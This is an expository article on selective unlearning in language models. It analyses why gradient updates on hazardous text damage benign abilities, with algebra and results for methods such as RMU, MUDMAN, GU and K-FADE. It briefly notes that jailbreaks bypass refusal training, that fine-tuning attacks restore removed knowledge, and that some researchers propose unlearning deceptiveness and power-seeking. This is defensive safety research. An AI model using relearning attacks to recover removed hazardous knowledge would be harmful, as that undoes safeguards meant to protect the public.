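# Selective unlearning in language models: why overly general targets damage benign capabilities

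## What unlearning is meant to do, and the claim about general targets

Machine unlearning means editing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. Most work on it has been for privacy and data removal, as Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Large language models gave the field a second purpose. They absorb much of what their training text contains, including facts that would help someone make a pathogen or attack a network, and habits such as abuse or flattery. A developer may want to remove some of this before release.

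Existing unlearning methods tend to damage abilities that nobody wanted to remove, and a little further training tends to bring the removed material back. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that both problems occur because the edits change internal features that harmful and harmless text share.

### Why refusal is not enough

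A developer who does not want a model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus usually trains it to refuse, but the knowledge stays in the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, point out that adversarial prompts ("jailbreaks") get past refusal training, whereas a model without the knowledge can reveal little even when jailbroken. The developer could instead filter the hazardous text out of the training data, but must do so before an expensive training run, and fine-tuning (a short round of further training on a small set of texts) can put the information back.

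Open weights are the clearest case. A company that serves a model through its own interface can monitor and patch it, but once the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy and fine-tune them, and the company cannot patch those copies. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) therefore ask for removal deep enough that an adversary cannot restore the content. Li and colleagues had set a weaker standard. They left fine-tuning after unlearning outside their threat model because a closed provider can run unlearning as the last step before serving a model, and they stated that unlearning on their benchmark does not address relearning in open models.

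The case for removal is less obvious for tendencies than for facts. Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, proposed unlearning deceptiveness and power-seeking. A commenter asked why ordinary refusal training would not be enough, since not exploring bad behaviour is a property of what the model does, not of information in its weights. The reply was that robust suppression would be enough, but later changes to the model are likely to disrupt the refusal mechanism.

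### Two sets of text and three demands

An unlearning run needs two sets of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains benign text used to protect or measure what it should keep. In the biology experiments of *RepSelect*, the forget set is 567 short sentences that paraphrase hazardous facts, and the retain set is 1,000 web documents on ordinary biology. The edited model must forget the target, keep its general capabilities, and resist attempts to recover what it forgot.

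Any one of these requirements is easy to meet alone. Randomly damaging the weights will make a model forget virology, for example, but also everything else. Meeting them together is hard, and even choosing a retain set is difficult. Li and colleagues collected benign biology and computing texts for this purpose, but used general Wikipedia text instead because their method worked better with it. Retain texts too close to the forget set, even harmless ones, taught the model some of the unlearned material again.

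### What an update changes inside the network

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from those before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Much of the evidence on this question comes from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) module, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, which feeds the next layer. Sondej and Yang edit only the MLP modules, reasoning that factual knowledge is stored mainly there.

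An MLP module is built from a few weight matrices. For each token a vector of numbers enters the matrix: the activation, $\mathbf{a}$. A different vector comes out. Training then works backwards from the loss, a score of how badly the model did. For ordinary text the loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for assigning blame through the layers, yields for each token an output gradient, $\mathbf{g}$, which says how the loss would change if the module's output changed. The weight update is the sum over tokens

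$$\Delta W = \sum_t \mathbf{g}_t \otimes \mathbf{a}_t .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the outer product, so the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the matrix is the $i$-th number of the gradient times the $j$-th number of the activation. Training subtracts a small multiple of $\Delta W$ from the weights. Simple unlearning does the same with the sign of the loss flipped, so each step makes the forget-set tokens less likely.

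An activation can contain many representations at once, each a direction in activation space that stands for some content. One may stand for France, another for the topic of capital cities, and another for the sentence having just reached the word "is". Under the formula, whichever representations are large in $\mathbf{a}_t$ get a large share of the update, even if they have nothing to do with the fact in question.

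Sorting these directions requires principal components (PCs). On a map with a dot for every house in a long river valley, the dots might spread over forty kilometres along the valley and barely one across it. The first principal component is the direction along the valley, since the dots vary most that way, and the second is the direction across it. Although the first component captures more of the variation, only the second shows which bank a house stands on. Collapsing the first component means sliding every dot along the valley until all of them lie on one line across the river, which removes their position along the valley but keeps each on its own bank.

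Activations have far more than two dimensions, but the procedure is the same. For a set of sentences about dangerous viruses, the hope is that the top PCs capture grammar and general biology, while the lower ones capture what distinguishes a particular fact. This has to be measured, because harmless text may not use the directions along which hazardous sentences vary most.

### The standard methods

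Six methods recur as points of comparison, and four of them work on the model's output. Gradient Difference (GradDiff) raises the cross-entropy on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, to work with only rejected answers, and uses the original model as a reference. SimNPO drops the reference model and adjusts the loss for the length of the text. UNDIAL trains the model towards an adjusted version of its own output scores.

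The other two methods act on the network's internal activations. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, pushes the hidden vectors for forget-set tokens at one chosen layer towards a large vector in a fixed random direction, so that later layers can extract little information from them. It also penalises any change in the vectors for retain-set tokens. Circuit Breakers lowers the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors align in direction) between the current and original residual streams on forget texts, down to zero. Like RMU, it also limits changes to the retain-set vectors. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) is a software framework that implements most of these methods and standardises their evaluation, and *RepSelect* takes its baselines from it.

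GradDiff, RMU and Circuit Breakers all rely on the retain set to limit or repair the damage that the forget term does. Sondej, Yang and Windys objected in their progress report that the weights are the product of very expensive training, and that a brief repair will not fix everything the forgetting broke. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), by other researchers, builds on RMU and similarly objects that RMU-style methods disturb activations without regard to which features they carry, although hazardous and benign knowledge overlap.

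### How to measure forgetting, damage and recovery

The usual test of forgetting is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) of 2024. It has 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so random guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on it. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing dangerous knowledge, the team asked about its precursors, neighbours and components, and removed anything sensitive. They kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions as a private test. Accuracy on these was close to accuracy on the public set both before and after unlearning, which makes the proxy reasonable at least for biology. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the benchmark, comparing a new method with NPO and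 RMU.

Damage to the rest of the model goes by the name of disruption. One yardstick is the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Sondej and Yang stop their own method once this loss exceeds 100.1% of its starting value. A limit of this kind is a disruption budget, and it keeps a method from looking good by wrecking the model. *RepSelect* replaces the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

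$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \sum_w p_0(w)\,\log\frac{p_0(w)}{p(w)},$$

where $p_0(w)$ and $p(w)$ are the probabilities that the original and the edited model give to $w$ as the next token. It is zero when the two models predict alike. Sondej and colleagues cap it at 0.01 on 128 WikiText passages, and prefer it because it is less noisy than the loss and grows almost steadily during unlearning. Many studies add MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects.

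Averages like these can hide large drops in individual subjects. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But MMLU scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply, and the researchers wrote that RMU "unlearns too much".

Recovery needs a separate test, since information may remain in a model's weights even when it no longer appears in the model's answers. Roger (2024), in *The Case for Unlearning That Removes Information from LLM Weights*, describes a test he developed with Aghyad Deeb. They take a set of independent facts, unlearn all of them, fine-tune the model on some, and ask about the others. If accuracy on the held-out facts rises, the information must still have been in the weights, because the fine-tuning texts did not contain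 it. If accuracy does not rise, that is weaker evidence of removal, since another attack might still succeed. None of the unlearning methods they tried came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning. Sondej and Yang use the same design, fine-tuning for 100 passes over 80% of the facts and testing on the remaining 20%. The result is the post-attack score, and a lower score means deeper forgetting.

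### The claim and its three parts

Sondej and Yang write that unlearning fails because it "targets representations which are too general". They give the example of unlearning "The capital of France is Paris". The unlearning loss only requires "Paris" to become less likely after the preceding words. The model can meet this requirement by losing the link between France and Paris, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or the expectation that an answer follows "is". Many harmless sentences depend on the last two. In a small Llama model, the update that unlearns the Paris sentence also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. This figure is the cosine similarity between two weight updates, so it measures how closely their directions match, not how often the model would give users wrong answers about Spain.

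The same idea explains why the hazardous knowledge is easy to recover. When an attacker fine-tunes the model on other biological text, the training repairs the damaged general features, which that text also uses. The hazardous facts then return because the edit had barely changed what was specific to them.

The same group has also offered a rival explanation. Their June 2025 progress report listed selectivity as one of several things that helped, along with meta-learning, in which the developer simulates the attacker's fine-tuning during unlearning. They guessed that unlearning switches a capability off early, after which backpropagation can no longer find it, so most of it survives. On this account, the edit is shallow because it stops too soon, not because it is made in the wrong place. Both explanations can be true. But the later paper on CIR, the method that Sondej and Yang built on their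 diagnosis, calls overly general targets "the root cause", which is a stronger claim and needs separate support. It can be divided into three claims.

(a) *Standard updates fall on representations that harmful and benign text share.* The algebra of the update shows how an edit for one sentence affects others with similar activations. Finding out how similar real activations are, and how much of each method's update lies along the shared directions, requires measurements inside trained models. Even a large overlap would not prove that the update damages benign capabilities, since changes along shared directions may be too small to matter or may cancel out.

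(b) *This placement causes the damage to benign capabilities.* Testing this claim requires interventions, such as filtering the shared directions out of an update while changing nothing else, or training a model that stores harmful and benign knowledge separately from the start, and then checking whether the damage shrinks. Measuring overlap is not enough, because the damage could have other causes. For example, Sondej and Yang observed that losses based on cosine similarity tend to inflate activations and disrupt the model more. Such a loss can fall because training adds a large vector in a random direction, without erasing anything.

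(c) *Avoiding shared representations gives deeper forgetting with less disruption.* Testing this requires comparing methods at equal levels of disruption, then running a relearning test on each. It also requires ablations, runs that leave out one component of a method at a time, because CIR and its successor RepSelect change more than the directions of the update, and a better loss function could account for part of any gain. Part (c) could fail even if the first two parts hold, because too little may remain to pick out the unwanted content once the shared directions are removed. Sondej and Yang concede that this danger is greatest for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations are often common across training texts, so a method that spares common representations might also spare the target.

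## Theory: how an update for one fact changes others, and how projection limits it

Every sentence passes through the same weight matrices, so an update that makes one sentence less likely also changes the model's response to others. The size of this effect depends on how much their activations overlap. Several methods try to limit it by using benign data to remove the part of each update that would damage benign capabilities.

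### The effect of one step on another input

A weight matrix $W$ turns an activation $\mathbf{a}$ into the output $W\mathbf{a}$. Suppose the forget set is a single token with activation $\mathbf{a}$, and $\mathbf{g}$ is the output gradient of the unlearning loss. A gradient step of size $\eta$, written out with its minus sign, changes the matrix by $\Delta W = -\eta\,\mathbf{g}\mathbf{a}^\top$. For any other input, with activation $\mathbf{a}'$, the output then changes by

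$$\Delta W\,\mathbf{a}' = -\eta\,\mathbf{g}\,(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}').$$

For any input, the output moves along $\mathbf{g}$ by an amount proportional to the dot product of the two activations. If the activations are at right angles, the output for the second input does not change.

Unlearning one fact can change a related one almost as much. Suppose "The capital of France is Paris" produces the activation $(3,1,0)$ and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" produces $(3,0,1)$. The first axis represents what the sentences share, such as the topic of capital cities, while the second is specific to France and the third to Spain. A step computed only from the Paris sentence to unlearn it changes the Paris output by $3\times3+1\times1=10$ units and the Madrid output by $3\times3=9$ units, or 9/10 as much.

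If the developer projects out the shared axis before forming the update, the update uses $(0,1,0)$ instead of $(3,1,0)$. The effect on Madrid drops to zero, but the effect on Paris also falls, from 10 to 1, so the developer must take a step ten times larger to remove the Paris fact as thoroughly as before.

In practice, no method finds the shared axis exactly. If 5% of the shared part remains, the update uses $(0.15,1,0)$. Its effect is $0.45+1=1.45$ on Paris and 0.45 on Madrid, so the effect on Madrid is still 31% as large. At equal forgetting, removing 95% of the shared part reduces the damage to Madrid from 9 units to about 3, which is only a two-thirds reduction. The remainder is small in the update, but it is multiplied by the large shared part of Madrid's activation, and the larger step needed for equal forgetting magnifies it further. To bring the ratio down to 5%, the filter would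 have to remove about 99.4% of the shared part. A rough estimate of what two texts share therefore gives much less protection than one might expect.

A change in output matters only if the model's predictions depend on it. Let $\mathbf{g}'$ be the output gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy on the Madrid sentence. To first order, that loss changes by

$$-\eta\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{g}')(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}').$$

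Unlearning flips the sign of the loss, so $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{g}'$ is negative when the two facts use the module's output in similar ways, and Madrid's loss rises. This requires both factors to be non-zero, so a method can protect the Madrid fact by collapsing the shared activations, the shared output gradients, or both.

Summing over all retain tokens and all weight matrices gives the general form. Write $\theta$ for all the weights as one long vector and $L_r$ for the retain loss. Then

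$$\Delta L_r \approx \langle \nabla L_r,\ \Delta\theta\rangle,$$

where the inner product multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The retain loss stays put, to first order, exactly when the update is at right angles to the retain gradient. The 84% similarity between the Paris and Madrid updates is an inner product of this kind, divided by the lengths of the two vectors.

### A-GEM: projecting against the average

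Correcting a gradient against stored data comes from continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) stores examples from each earlier task. Before each step, it replaces the new task's gradient with the nearest vector that does not raise the loss on any earlier task. This requires solving an optimisation problem with one constraint per earlier task. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) greatly reduced the computation by constraining only the average loss over the earlier tasks, estimated from one random batch of stored examples.

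Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss with respect to the weights and $\mathbf{r}$ the gradient of the retain loss. In unlearning, benign text plays the part of the earlier tasks. If $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{r}\ge 0$, the two gradients do not conflict and A-GEM leaves $\mathbf{u}$ alone. Otherwise it takes the nearest vector that removes the conflict, following the projection problem set out in *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019). The solution subtracts the part of $\mathbf{u}$ that lies along $\mathbf{r}$:

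$$\tilde{\mathbf{u}} = \mathbf{u} - \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{r}}\,\mathbf{r}.$$

Suppose the Madrid sentence is the whole retain set, and the facts about capitals differ only in their activations. The projection turns the Paris update from $(3,1,0)$ into $(0.3,1,-0.9)$. The new update has an effect of 1.9 on Paris and, as intended, $0.9-0.9=0$ on Madrid. However, it keeps a tenth of the shared part. The negative entry on the Spain axis cancels this for Madrid, but not for "The capital of Italy is Rome", which has 3 on the shared axis and 1 on an axis of its own. The effect on Rome is therefore 0.9, or 47% of the effect on Paris.

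More retain data protects other facts better. If $\mathbf{r}$ averages over ten capitals instead of one, their specific parts shrink relative to the shared part, and the update affects an eleventh capital only 9% as strongly as Paris. Texts outside the retain data are protected only to the extent that the average isolates what the retained texts have in common with them.

A-GEM may also permit an update that harms one earlier task, provided that the tasks benefit on average (*Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory*, 2024). In unlearning, an update could therefore damage performance on virology and still pass the test because it slightly improves many other subjects.

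### MUDMAN: a sign test for every weight

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, apply a stricter rule, which they call Disruption Masking. For each individual weight $i$,

$$\tilde u_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}(u_i)=\operatorname{sign}(r_i),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every product $\tilde u_i r_i$ is then positive or zero, so a small step along the masked gradient cannot raise the retain loss whose gradient is $\mathbf{r}$. A-GEM requires only that the sum of these products be positive or zero, so benefit through one weight can offset harm through another. MUDMAN takes the signs for its mask from a decaying running average of retain gradients, so that the mask reflects more than the current batch.

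The mask is meant to avoid damage rather than repair it afterwards, but MUDMAN still takes an ordinary training step on the retain set in every round. It also uses meta-learning and normalisation. In the meta-learning part, MUDMAN periodically copies the model, trains the copy on the forget set as an attacker would, computes the unlearning gradient on the copy and applies it to the main model. Normalisation divides the unlearning gradient by its overall length so that forgetting does not slow down as the gradient shrinks.

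The team tested MUDMAN on three models with between 14 million and about 1 billion parameters. One task was to remove the models' ability to write Python while keeping their performance on WikiText. Another was to remove hazardous biology knowledge, measured by WMDP, with at most a one-point drop in MMLU accuracy. The search for each method ran hundreds of trials, each ending with a fixed amount of relearning. The paper reports a 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also simulates an attacker.

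According to the ablations, most of this improvement comes from the mask. Meta-learning and normalisation clearly helped on the biology task, but in the other experiments removing one of them sometimes made no significant difference. The mask's larger contribution supports selectivity over the explanation in the group's own progress report, that unlearning switches a capability off too early. But the comparison has weaknesses. It used a reduced version of TAR, without the initial step of adding noise to the representations. The attack also fine-tuned the model on the same kind of text, without the separation between relearned and tested facts that Roger and Deeb recommend, as Sondej and colleagues acknowledge.

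The mask also ignores magnitudes. When the retain loss hardly depends on a weight, the sign of $r_i$ is mostly noise, so the mask discards about half of the changes to such weights for no benefit. When a sample of retain text gives the wrong sign, the mask lets the whole harmful change through. Sondej and colleagues later found in *RepSelect* that masking whole rows and columns of the matrix is more accurate than masking single weights.

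### Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning: a protected subspace

One average gradient is a thin description of everything a model should keep. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, replace it with the subspace $T_r$ that the gradients of many retain examples span, meaning all the directions one can reach by adding and scaling those gradients. They split each forget gradient into two parts,

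$$\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{u}_{\parallel} + \mathbf{u}_{\perp}.$$

The tangential part $\mathbf{u}_{\parallel}$ lies inside $T_r$ and changes the loss on retain examples. The orthogonal part $\mathbf{u}_{\perp}$ is perpendicular to all of their gradients. The method (GU) discards the tangential part and updates the model with the orthogonal one. Because this protects each example separately, gains on some examples cannot offset losses on others, as they can in A-GEM. Zhou and colleagues measure entanglement by the length of $\mathbf{u}_{\parallel}$.

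Adam, the optimiser most people use for language models, rescales each weight's gradient according to its recent size, so two vectors at right angles before the rescaling may no longer be at right angles afterwards. GU therefore measures angles with an inner product based on the optimiser, $\langle\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}\rangle_H=\mathbf{x}^\top H\mathbf{y}$, where $H$ is a diagonal matrix built from Adam's running average of squared gradients.

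Zhou and colleagues prove that, among all steps of a given length that leave the retain loss unchanged to first order, the step along $-\mathbf{u}_{\perp}$ reduces the unlearning loss fastest. If the retain gradient changes smoothly, with a constant $M$ that limits how quickly, a step of size $\rho$ obeys

$$L_r(\theta+\Delta\theta)\ \le\ L_r(\theta)+\frac{M}{2}\,\rho^2\,\|\mathbf{u}_{\perp}\|_H^2 .$$

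Halving the step size cuts the possible damage per step to a quarter. GU can also add ordinary training on the retain set, confined to $T_r$, which lowers the retain loss if the steps are small enough. When the forget gradient lies entirely inside $T_r$, the projected step is zero, and no update can reduce the unlearning loss without changing the retain loss.

The implemented method follows the theorem only approximately. It estimates $T_r$ from small batches and projects only some of the tensors, mainly those in the last few layers. It can also keep some of the tangential part, up to half the length of the orthogonal part, choosing the pieces by their signs. According to the paper's appendix, the guarantee may not hold under a selection rule of this kind.

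GU is an add-on for existing methods. In the main test, GU was added to eight of them, including GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and UNDIAL. The test used the TOFU benchmark, in which a model is fine-tuned on facts about fictitious authors and must then forget some of the authors. Testing each method with three model sizes and three sizes of forget set gave 72 comparisons.

| Measure | Better with GU | Unchanged | Worse with GU |
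|---|---|---|---|
| Retained facts (extraction strength) | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Forgotten facts (extraction strength) | 38 | 13 | 21 |
| Privacy (resemblance to a model that never saw the data) | 49 | 0 | 23 |
| General utility | 62 | 0 | 10 |

Extraction strength measures how easily the model can be made to reproduce a text. The gains are much more consistent for retention than for forgetting, as expected from a method that only removes parts of the update. None of the four measures got worse in 29 of the 72 cases, and all four never got worse together. Some gains were large. With SimNPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1% of the authors to forget, extraction strength fell from 0.31 to 0.12 on the forgotten facts and stayed at about 0.83 on the retained facts.

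Results on the cybersecurity questions of WMDP are weaker. Adding GU to SimNPO changed accuracy on the hazardous questions from 41.9% to 41.8%. The original model scored 44.5%, so little was forgotten either way. WGA, a method that reweights the forget loss, had lowered hazardous accuracy to 24.6%, but it damaged the model so badly that its MMLU score was 25.5%, about the same as guessing. Adding GU to WGA brought MMLU back up to 55.0% but also raised hazardous accuracy to 38.2%, so the projection prevented most of the forgetting along with the damage.

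A basis with a single retain direction suppressed the forgotten facts as well as a basis with 32 (extraction strength 0.12 for both, against 0.28 without GU). If one direction is enough, the richer subspace that distinguishes GU from A-GEM may contribute little to the practical gain on this benchmark. None of the four measures includes a relearning test, so the results support the claim that GU spares benign text but don't show how thoroughly the model forgot the facts.

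### A quadratic limit on retain damage

GU builds its subspace using the KL divergence between the edited and original models on retain text. The two models are identical before the first step, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Every direction therefore appears harmless to first order. Any increase in the divergence from the first step comes from second-order terms, which the projection does not account for.

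McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, limit the second-order term directly. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights, the divergence on the retain set is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta .$$

The matrix $G$, called the Gauss–Newton matrix, describes how strongly each combination of weight changes moves the model's predictions on retain text. The best update reduces the unlearning loss as much as possible while keeping $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ below a fixed limit. At that optimum the unlearning gradient $\mathbf{u}$ has to be proportional to $-G\delta$, since otherwise one could shift the update a little and forget more at the same cost. Solving for the update gives

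$$\delta \propto -\,G^{-1}\mathbf{u}.$$

$G$ has one row and one column per weight, so for an 8-billion-parameter model it has about $6\times10^{19}$ entries. Earlier second-order methods for language models kept only the diagonal, which ignored all interactions between weights. McKinney and colleagues instead use K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which treats each weight matrix separately and approximates its part of $G$ with two much smaller matrices.

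Those two matrices follow from the outer-product form of the gradient. For one retain token with activation $\mathbf{a}$ and output gradient $\mathbf{g}$, a change $\Delta W$ alters the loss by about $\mathbf{g}^\top\Delta W\,\mathbf{a}$. If one draws the next tokens from the model's own predictions, these changes average to zero, and the KL divergence is about half their mean square. Assuming also that activations and output gradients vary independently, and ignoring interactions between positions in the text, the mean square equals

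$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g\,\Delta W\,\Sigma_a\,\Delta W^\top\right),$$

where $\Sigma_a$ is the average of $\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^\top$ and $\Sigma_g$ the average of $\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^\top$ over the retain set. Minimising the unlearning loss $L$ under a limit on this quantity gives, up to sign, the optimum that Sondej and colleagues state in *RepSelect*:

$$\Delta W \propto \Sigma_g^{-1}\,\nabla_W L\,\Sigma_a^{-1}.$$

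The middle factor, $\nabla_W L$, is the ordinary unlearning gradient. The factor on its right divides the gradient's component along each activation direction by that direction's variance on retain text, so the update shrinks along directions that retain text activates strongly and grows along those it activates weakly. The left factor, $\Sigma_g^{-1}$, does the same on the output side, shrinking changes to the outputs that most affect predictions on retain text.

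In the capitals example, suppose the variance on retain text is 9 along the shared axis and 0.1 along the France axis. Dividing $(3,1,0)$ by these values gives $(0.33,10,0)$. The effect is now 1 on Madrid and 11 on Paris, so Madrid changes 9% as much as Paris, compared with 90% without the division. The variances determine how much of each axis to keep, so nobody has to identify the shared axis.

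Inverting $G$ can also produce an enormous change, because a direction that retain text hardly uses has a variance near zero, and the inverse divides by that variance. McKinney and colleagues report that $G$ is often close to singular, which makes the step numerically unstable, so they add a damping term and use $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$. This amounts to an additional penalty on moving the weights far from their starting values. However, damping also makes the update less selective. Adding 1 to both variances in the example turns the update into $(0.3,0.91,0)$, and Madrid again changes half as much as Paris.

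For a linear model with a strictly convex loss, trained to its optimum, the Gauss–Newton step also approximates retraining without the forget set, which is an independent reason to choose it. The step has the same form as the estimate obtained by calculating how the best weights change as the forget set's influence on training decreases, then extrapolating to zero influence. McKinney and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks by treating the network as linear around its current weights, but they state that it carries no guarantee there.

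Their method, K-FADE, takes only a few such steps. On TOFU, a single step produced a model that had higher utility than earlier methods achieved and more closely resembled a model trained without the forgotten data. On WMDP, K-FADE suppressed the hazardous answers and changed outputs on the retain set less than earlier methods did. The KL divergence was also generally smaller on instruction-following prompts, even though the estimate of $G$ did not use such prompts. This is some evidence that the protection extends beyond the retain set.

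Fine-tuning still weakened the forgetting. The proposed remedy is for a company that offers fine-tuning through its own interface to reapply the stored K-FADE update afterwards, which often still worked. This does not help once the weights are public. The weakening also bears on the claim that avoiding shared representations makes forgetting deeper, because designing the update to have little effect on retain text did not make it hard to reverse.

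### Where the approximations give out

These results all describe a small step from the current weights, but selective updates tend to need large steps. In the first example, the collapsed update had to be ten times larger to have the same effect on Paris. At equal forgetting, the update's squared length, which controls the second-order damage in GU's bound, rises from 10 to 100 units. Selectivity therefore removes first-order damage but allows more second-order damage. Recomputing the retain gradients as the weights move, as MUDMAN and GU do, helps only partly because it doesn't undo the damage from earlier steps.

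The algebra also treats each weight matrix separately. In a real network, a change to layer 5 alters the activations that enter layer 6, so the activations from benign text may gain a component along a direction that was assumed to be unused when layer 6 was edited. Two edits that are harmless separately can therefore do damage together. K-FAC's approximation omits these interactions between layers.

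Retain data are the theory's weakest point because they are its only source of information about what to keep. Zhou and colleagues list the need for representative retain data as a limitation of their method. A direction with almost no variance in a thousand web pages on biology may still matter for organic chemistry or Portuguese, and the optimal update changes such directions most. Conversely, if the retain set contains traces of the hazardous material, the same formulas will protect that material.

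These equations limit the damage to benign text, but they also don't include an attacker, so they don't establish whether later fine-tuning can restore what the update removed. Sondej and colleagues add a proposition about this in *RepSelect*, but it requires a further assumption about which directions the attacker's training will change.

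## Measurements: what harmful and benign text share inside a model

Researchers have to measure how much the activations and gradients of harmful and benign text overlap in a trained model, because the algebra of a weight update doesn't determine it. They have compared the gradients of single sentences, measured which directions whole collections of text use, and recorded which benign answers get worse after unlearning.

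### One fact compared with its neighbours

In *RepSelect*, Sondej and colleagues computed the weight gradient that would make Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, less likely to predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is". They computed the same kind of gradient for other sentences and measured its cosine similarity to the Paris gradient. They did not run any unlearning.

| Sentence | Overlap with the Paris gradient |
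|---|---|
| "The capital of Spain is Madrid" | 84% |
| The Paris fact in German | 54% |
| The Paris fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The Paris fact in Russian | 16% |
| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| What water, salt or diamond contains | 7–10% |
| The nationality of Napoleon or Mozart | 4–12% |
| "The library is quiet" | −1% |

In the earlier paper on CIR, Sondej and Yang describe the top figure as unlearning the Madrid fact "84% as strongly" as the Paris fact. This holds only if the two gradients are equally long. Write $\mathbf{u}$ for the Paris gradient and $\mathbf{m}$ for the Madrid one. After a small step along $\mathbf{u}$, the effect on Madrid's loss relative to the effect on Paris's is

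$$\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{m}}{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}}=\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{m})\,\frac{\|\mathbf{m}\|}{\|\mathbf{u}\|}.$$

If the Madrid gradient were half as long, the relative effect would be 42%.

The translations fit less well with the idea that general *content* causes the overlap. The Portuguese sentence states the same fact as the English one and ends in the same word, yet it overlaps with the English sentence less than a sentence about salt and sodium does. Sondej and colleagues suggest that German and Spanish score higher because "ist" and "es" resemble "is". Four languages are weak evidence for this, especially since the Portuguese sentence contains the word "capital". Still, sentence form seems to matter at least as much as meaning, and a developer might have to unlearn a fact separately in each language.

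Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, reach a similar view from the TOFU benchmark of fictitious authors. They compared the forgotten question-and-answer pairs, which ask for an author's full name, with benign text that either asked other questions about the same authors or asked for the full names of different authors. Inside the unlearned model, the same-format questions were much closer to the forgotten ones, in both representations and gradients. As a remedy, they paraphrase the forget set into varied sentence forms before unlearning, and they report that this also reduces the loss of utility. If shared form explains most of the overlap, 84% probably overstates what hazardous and benign prose have in common, because ordinary texts seldom follow one template.

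Form also explains only part of the overlap. Sondej and Yang found that false sentences hardly overlap with the Paris fact. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one does not change the activations before the answer, so the difference must come from the output gradients. This fits the first-order formula, in which damage requires both the activations and the output gradients to overlap.

### Superposition

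The representations of two sentences about capitals overlap partly because the sentences share content. But representations of unrelated content can also overlap, because a vector of $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, and a language model has far more than $d$ things to represent. The model can fit more of them by using directions that are only roughly at right angles, though this causes some interference. Researchers call this superposition.

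The simplest example is three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair has a dot product of −1/2, so an update that changes the response to one direction by 1 unit changes the response to each of the others by half a unit in the opposite direction. A developer can protect the second direction by projecting it out of the update, which leaves three quarters of the effect on the first. Protecting the third as well leaves nothing, because the second and third directions span the plane. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and much weaker interference, but protecting every benign representation exactly may still make the edit impossible.

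Sondej and Yang use superposition to explain why deleting single entries of an activation vector filtered out disruption less cleanly than projecting out whole directions. One entry can help encode several representations, only some of which are relevant to the unwanted fact. They take the idea from earlier work on toy networks and do not measure superposition in Llama. A cosine between two gradients cannot distinguish interference caused by superposition from content the texts share.

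### Which directions hazardous and benign biology use

A broader measurement in *RepSelect* covers whole collections of text. Sondej and colleagues recorded the activations entering the MLP module at layer 10 while the model read the biology forget set. They used singular value decomposition to find the principal components of these activations, and ranked these directions by how much the activations vary along each. Then they measured how much the activations from ordinary biology web pages vary along the same directions. Each percentage in the table is a share of the total activation variance for that set of texts.

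| Components | Llama-3.1-8B: forget | Retain | Ratio | Qwen3.5-9B: forget | Retain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 (top tier) | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 | 24.2% | 6.7% | 3.6 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 | 10.3% | 3.9% | 2.7 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 | 14.3% | 6.3% | 2.3 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 | 16.5% | 9.8% | 1.7 |
| 300–400 (bottom tier) | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 | 4.6% | 3.5% | 1.3 |

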